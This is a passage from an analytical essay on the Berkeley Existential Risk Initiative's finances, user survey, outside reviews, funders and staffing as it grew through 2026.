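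The last of these is $10,000 a year. A university's paperwork could use up a noticeable part of a grant that size, so BERI's advantage per dollar is probably largest here. Bowman's project suits BERI particularly well because building a dataset often means paying many people small amounts for labelling. The four grants total $164,400, less than 3% of what BERI received for MATS, but they partly fulfil the 2017 hope that BERI could serve other institutions.

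In October 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave $70,000 to the programme through which BERI finds such groups. Researchers apply, and BERI supports those it selects on a trial basis. Open Philanthropy intended the grant to enlarge the 2024 cohort. BERI had taken on twice as many new groups in 2023 as in any earlier year. But its spending on trial collaborations fell from $220,664 in 2023 to $196,602 in 2024. The grant may still have enlarged the cohort, since BERI could have spent less on each group. Spending on its main collaborations also rose by almost $1.5 million, some of which may have gone to groups that had finished their trials.

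### The Future of Humanity Institute

BERI's 2017 proposal named one likely client outside Berkeley, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 the charity Founders Pledge gave BERI $1,596,000 for six purposes, including support for the institute, according to tax filings collected by Grantable.

According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Money and quick hiring could not solve this problem, and the institute closed in April 2024.

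Even during the freeze, BERI could in principle have hired an assistant for the institute's researchers or paid for a workshop, since neither requires an Oxford contract. But it could not give anyone an Oxford post. If it had offered every departing researcher the same salary, they would have become BERI employees and the institute would still have closed. A faculty trying to limit a group's growth may also resent an outside charity that helps the group expand, although there is no sign that this happened at Oxford.

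It was still possible to work with other parts of Oxford despite the dispute, since the Oxford Martin initiative belongs to the same university. But the institute could not leave Oxford the way MATS could leave BERI. MATS's staff worked for BERI, and its money was in BERI's accounts, so both could move to a new charity within about a year. In a collaboration, the university keeps the group's posts, most of its grants, and the power to close it. CHAI is in that position too, since most of its money from Open Philanthropy went to UC Berkeley.

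## What users, outside reviewers and BERI's accounts say

BERI sent its anonymous January 2022 survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and received 28 replies. On average, respondents said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of the researchers' own time. BERI apparently made no difference to speed or effort in the remaining projects, about 11%.

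On average, respondents also said that BERI had made 1% of projects slower or more difficult. Of the 23 people who answered this question, one said 20% and the other 22 said zero.

The survey probably makes BERI look somewhat better than it was. BERI ran it and chose to send it to 47 people it had helped in 2021 and 11 who had worked with it especially closely before then. Somebody who tried BERI once in 2019 and gave up would probably not have received it. People who found BERI useful were also more likely to reply. The 35% would fall to about 17% if all 30 people who did not reply had answered zero, and rise to 69% if they had all answered 100%. The true figure is probably a little below 35%, but even 17% would mean one project in six depended on BERI, which is a good result for cheap administrative help.

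A bigger problem is that the average gives each respondent equal weight, however many projects they had. Suppose one researcher had two projects and couldn't have done either without BERI, while another had 20 and couldn't have done two of them. Their answers would be 100% and 10%, which average 55%, but only four of the 22 projects, or 18%, would have depended on BERI. A software subscription may also count as much as a year of an engineer's time. A donor therefore can't use the percentages to work out what share of the money made a project possible.

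Respondents had some reason to give generous answers, because they were getting free help and wanted it to continue. But more than half of the projects fell into the "slower or harder" group, which is fairly modest praise and matches CHAI's experience.

BERI published only four answers about what people disliked. One was "I can't think of anything", and another was a wish that there were more of BERI. A third respondent said BERI's advice was about 90% good, but that it would sometimes have been better to ignore it. The last answer came from someone who lost BERI's support when they left an organisation and had to move their operations elsewhere. This is a real gap, since a researcher between jobs may need administrative help more than one supported by a university.

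Five of the ten favourable comments praised the respondent's contact at BERI. Sawyer Bernath, the director, was BERI's only core employee at the time, so much of this praise was probably for him.

### Outside judgements

The most useful outside opinion comes from a donor who writes under the pseudonym Larks. He has a background in institutional investment and had reviewed AI safety organisations every year since 2016. In December 2021 he wrote that BERI would probably have been his second choice for his own donation, after the Long-Term Future Fund. He wrote this in rot13, a simple cipher, so that readers could make up their own minds first.

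Larks thought that AI safety needed university groups to connect it to mainstream academia, but that these groups could be inefficient because they depended on the central university and their academics were fairly independent. BERI gave donors a way to help particular groups. He ranked it highly partly because there were few alternatives, as he thought many of the organisations doing the best research were companies, already had enough money or disclosed too little for him to judge them.

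He said he had many conflicts of interest, including some he could not disclose, and told readers to assume that he might have one with any organisation he reviewed. He asked them not to treat his choice as a recommendation. He also worked mainly from public information and a few emailed questions, so he was judging BERI's model more than its results.

Larks thought BERI exercised its judgement when choosing groups, and was quite unlikely to refuse a request from them unless it was illegal or something similar. If so, BERI would have few refusals to enter in the record it had promised to keep, and would no longer be filtering out tasks that a university could handle. Larks advised people who disliked BERI's choice of groups not to fund it.

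Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, describe a $250,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to BERI for a year of a software developer's time. The developer would work on a library of "Seldonian" algorithms for Philip Thomas, a professor whose laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst collaborated with BERI. These machine learning methods let a user specify unwanted behaviour and limit the chance of it. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, liked the general framework more than the existing algorithms.

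Hubinger's main worry was that Thomas had very little experience of hiring or managing engineers. He and BERI both gave Thomas some help with this. Such help is something BERI could offer beyond quick payment, since a university's personnel office may know how to process a hire but not how to pick a good engineer. But Hubinger was judging the project, not BERI, and he wrote before anyone could know how it had turned out. A further $150,000 for BERI's work with the same laboratory came from Jaan Tallinn in late 2022, which is mildly encouraging.

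Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any review of what its grants to BERI achieved. It was presumably satisfied enough to keep making them, but most of the later grants were for programmes it wanted to fund anyway. Larks suggested that others had not filled the gap because almost everyone capable of evaluating Open Philanthropy's work had either taken its money or might want to.

### Who paid for BERI itself

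BERI's largest donor in its first five years was Tallinn, not Open Philanthropy. According to the EA Forum's page on BERI, by July 2022 Tallinn had given more than $7 million, Open Philanthropy more than $3.3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million and other donors about $5 million. The Open Philanthropy figure looks out of date, because the grants it had announced by then total about $4.5 million, but that is still much less than Tallinn gave.

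Little of Open Philanthropy's money was core funding. The 2017 grant included $162,490 for core operations. Open Philanthropy later gave $150,000 in general support, probably in January 2020, and another $100,000 in 2022. These total about $412,000, or 3.5% of the roughly $11.7 million it is known to have given BERI. At BERI's 2023 rate of spending on management, $412,000 would last about fourteen months.

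Other donors were therefore probably paying much of the cost of running BERI, which handled Open Philanthropy's project grants. That made the grants look cheaper than they were, unless some of them included an allowance for BERI's costs. It also put BERI's own funding at risk, because donors who care about CHAI or MATS have more reason to fund them than to pay for BERI's administration.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises mainly Tallinn on grants, recommended $60,000 in general support for BERI in the second half of 2023 and $126,000 in 2024, but lists none for 2025. In 2026 it recommended $549,000, with $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. That would cover about a year and a half of core costs at the 2023 rate, or less if BERI hires more people.

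Other donors also used BERI to help CHAI. Between late 2021 and early 2023, the same fund recommended almost $1.3 million for the collaboration, including $250,000 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Any estimate of what Open Philanthropy's money achieved at CHAI has to allow for this funding as well as the direct grants to the university.

### Tallinn's grantmaking and the FTX money

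Some of Tallinn's $7 million went to grants rather than services for universities. BERI used to pass his donations on to other charities, and in autumn 2018 it ran a grants competition for individuals. In 2019 it decided to stop making grants to other charities, according to *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund took over some of the work. BERI provided about $2 million of Tallinn's money to start the fund.

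The two organisations remained close. Andrew Critch, BERI's founder, oversaw the handover and became one of the fund's two advisers while still on BERI's board. The other adviser had also been on the board. Bernath says he never took part in the fund's operations or evaluations, and he thought doing so would have been a major conflict of interest. Critch's position was more awkward, although he could not have awarded BERI money alone because the fund combines the views of many evaluators. Given these ties, the fund's early grants to BERI are weak evidence that independent outsiders thought well of it.

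BERI was probably right to drop its grantmaking. Choosing which charities to fund takes different skills from buying a laptop quickly, and BERI had very few people to do either.

BERI also received $100,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and Bernath, posting as sawyer, asked on the EA Forum that day when grantees should voluntarily return their money. In February 2024 BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after a settlement. The repayment may be part of the $389,745 that BERI recorded as returned to funders in 2023, although BERI announced it after that year ended.

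FTX's creditors could make legal claims against grantees, so a settlement isn't quite the voluntary return Bernath had asked about. A $100,000 loss was still noticeable for a charity with modest core funding, unless the money had been set aside for a project.

### Growth

BERI told Larks in late 2021 that it planned to spend about $2 million in 2022. It spent $3.4 million, and then twice that in 2023, mostly because of MATS. The revenue and spending figures below come from tax filings collected by Grantable. The employee counts come from two similar sites, Intellispect for 2022 and Cause IQ for 2023.

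| Year | Revenue | Spending | Employees | Core staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,796,484 | $2,449,349 | – | 1 |
| 2022 | $6,862,246 | $3,434,694 | 17 | 1 |
| 2023 | $7,268,852 | $6,952,488 | 30 | 2 by the end of the year |

Nearly all of the 30 employees worked inside the groups BERI supported and had no part in running BERI, as Elizabeth explained when advertising for a deputy. BERI ended 2023 with $7 million in assets, though much of that money must have belonged to particular projects.

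The number of groups grew even faster. BERI had 14 collaborations at the time of the survey and 37 university groups by January 2024 (BERI 2024). By April 2026 it was reporting more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million "in grants" in 2025, without specifying whether it had received that sum or paid it out. BERI spent only $3.2 million on everything other than MATS in 2023, so either way the work that remained after MATS left seems to have grown a lot.

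The count of 115 is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. BERI's *Our featured collaborations* includes fellowship programmes and policy initiatives as well as university laboratories. The average collaboration is also smaller. BERI's total spending in 2021 was about $175,000 per collaboration, whereas $8.26 million across 115 collaborations is about $72,000 each.

### What the demand is worth as evidence

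Because BERI's help is free, the number of collaborations is weak evidence of its value. Where groups have their grants sent is a bit more informative, because they often have a choice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sent $380,000 for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory to the university in early 2023, then $329,000 for the same laboratory to BERI in 2026. For whatever reason, the laboratory had switched from the university's own channel to BERI.

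But most university groups in the 2026 round did not use BERI. Six of the fund's grants for groups or projects at Cornell, Stanford, Munich, Vanderbilt and Berkeley went to the universities themselves, and two went through BERI. One of the six was $15,000 for a workshop at UC Berkeley, almost exactly the kind of small, short job BERI began with. These groups may have had helpful administrators or not known about BERI, but their choice suggests that universities often handle grants well enough.

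Most of the project money that the fund sent through BERI in 2026 was for groups that are not obviously part of any university. The largest recipient, the Oxford China Policy Lab, was due about $1.4 million in 2026, after receiving $10,000 through BERI in late 2022. BERI is probably acting as a fiscal sponsor for these groups, as it did for MATS. Open Philanthropy's original argument about slow universities does not apply to this work, and the fund also sends project money through several other charities. A project's choice of BERI over those charities is better evidence of BERI's quality than a professor's acceptance of free help, but weaker evidence that BERI was needed, since another sponsor could presumably have taken the project on.

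### Dependence on a few people

Demand also matters less if BERI cannot keep up with it. If both core employees spent 35% of a 40-hour week on direct support, as Elizabeth did, each of the 37 groups in early 2024 could have had about 45 minutes of their time a week. With 115 groups and the same staff, it would be about 15 minutes. These averages are rough, because many groups will need nothing for weeks and larger ones have their own BERI employees. Still, a staff shortage would slow replies first, and users had praised fast replies most in 2022.

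BERI already shows signs of strain. In a typical two weeks, Elizabeth recorded 80 pieces of work, none longer than two and a half hours. BERI's blog post in spring 2026, *Coming Up for Air*, was its first in nearly two years. Its *Transparency* page listed annual reports for 2020 to 2023 but none for 2024, although BERI had updated the page's donor list in July 2025. If BERI stops reporting when it is busy, donors will know less about its work during its fastest growth.

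BERI has survived changes of leadership before. Bernath replaced Critch in 2020 and has since stepped down, but remains secretary and a board member. Elizabeth seems to have succeeded him, judging by her wish for a new deputy to help her carry the work forward. This record is reassuring for such a small charity, although the previous director seems to have stayed close by after each handover so far.

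In April 2026 BERI was looking for another deputy, at $110,000 to $150,000 a year, who would eventually run the organisation. The duties included accounting, legal work, human resources, fiscal sponsorship, cross-border compliance and direct support for collaborators, which BERI acknowledged would be five or six jobs at a larger organisation. Another employee would ease the workload, but it is hard to find someone good at all of these. If the new deputy left early, BERI could again rely on one person, this time with more than a hundred groups to support.
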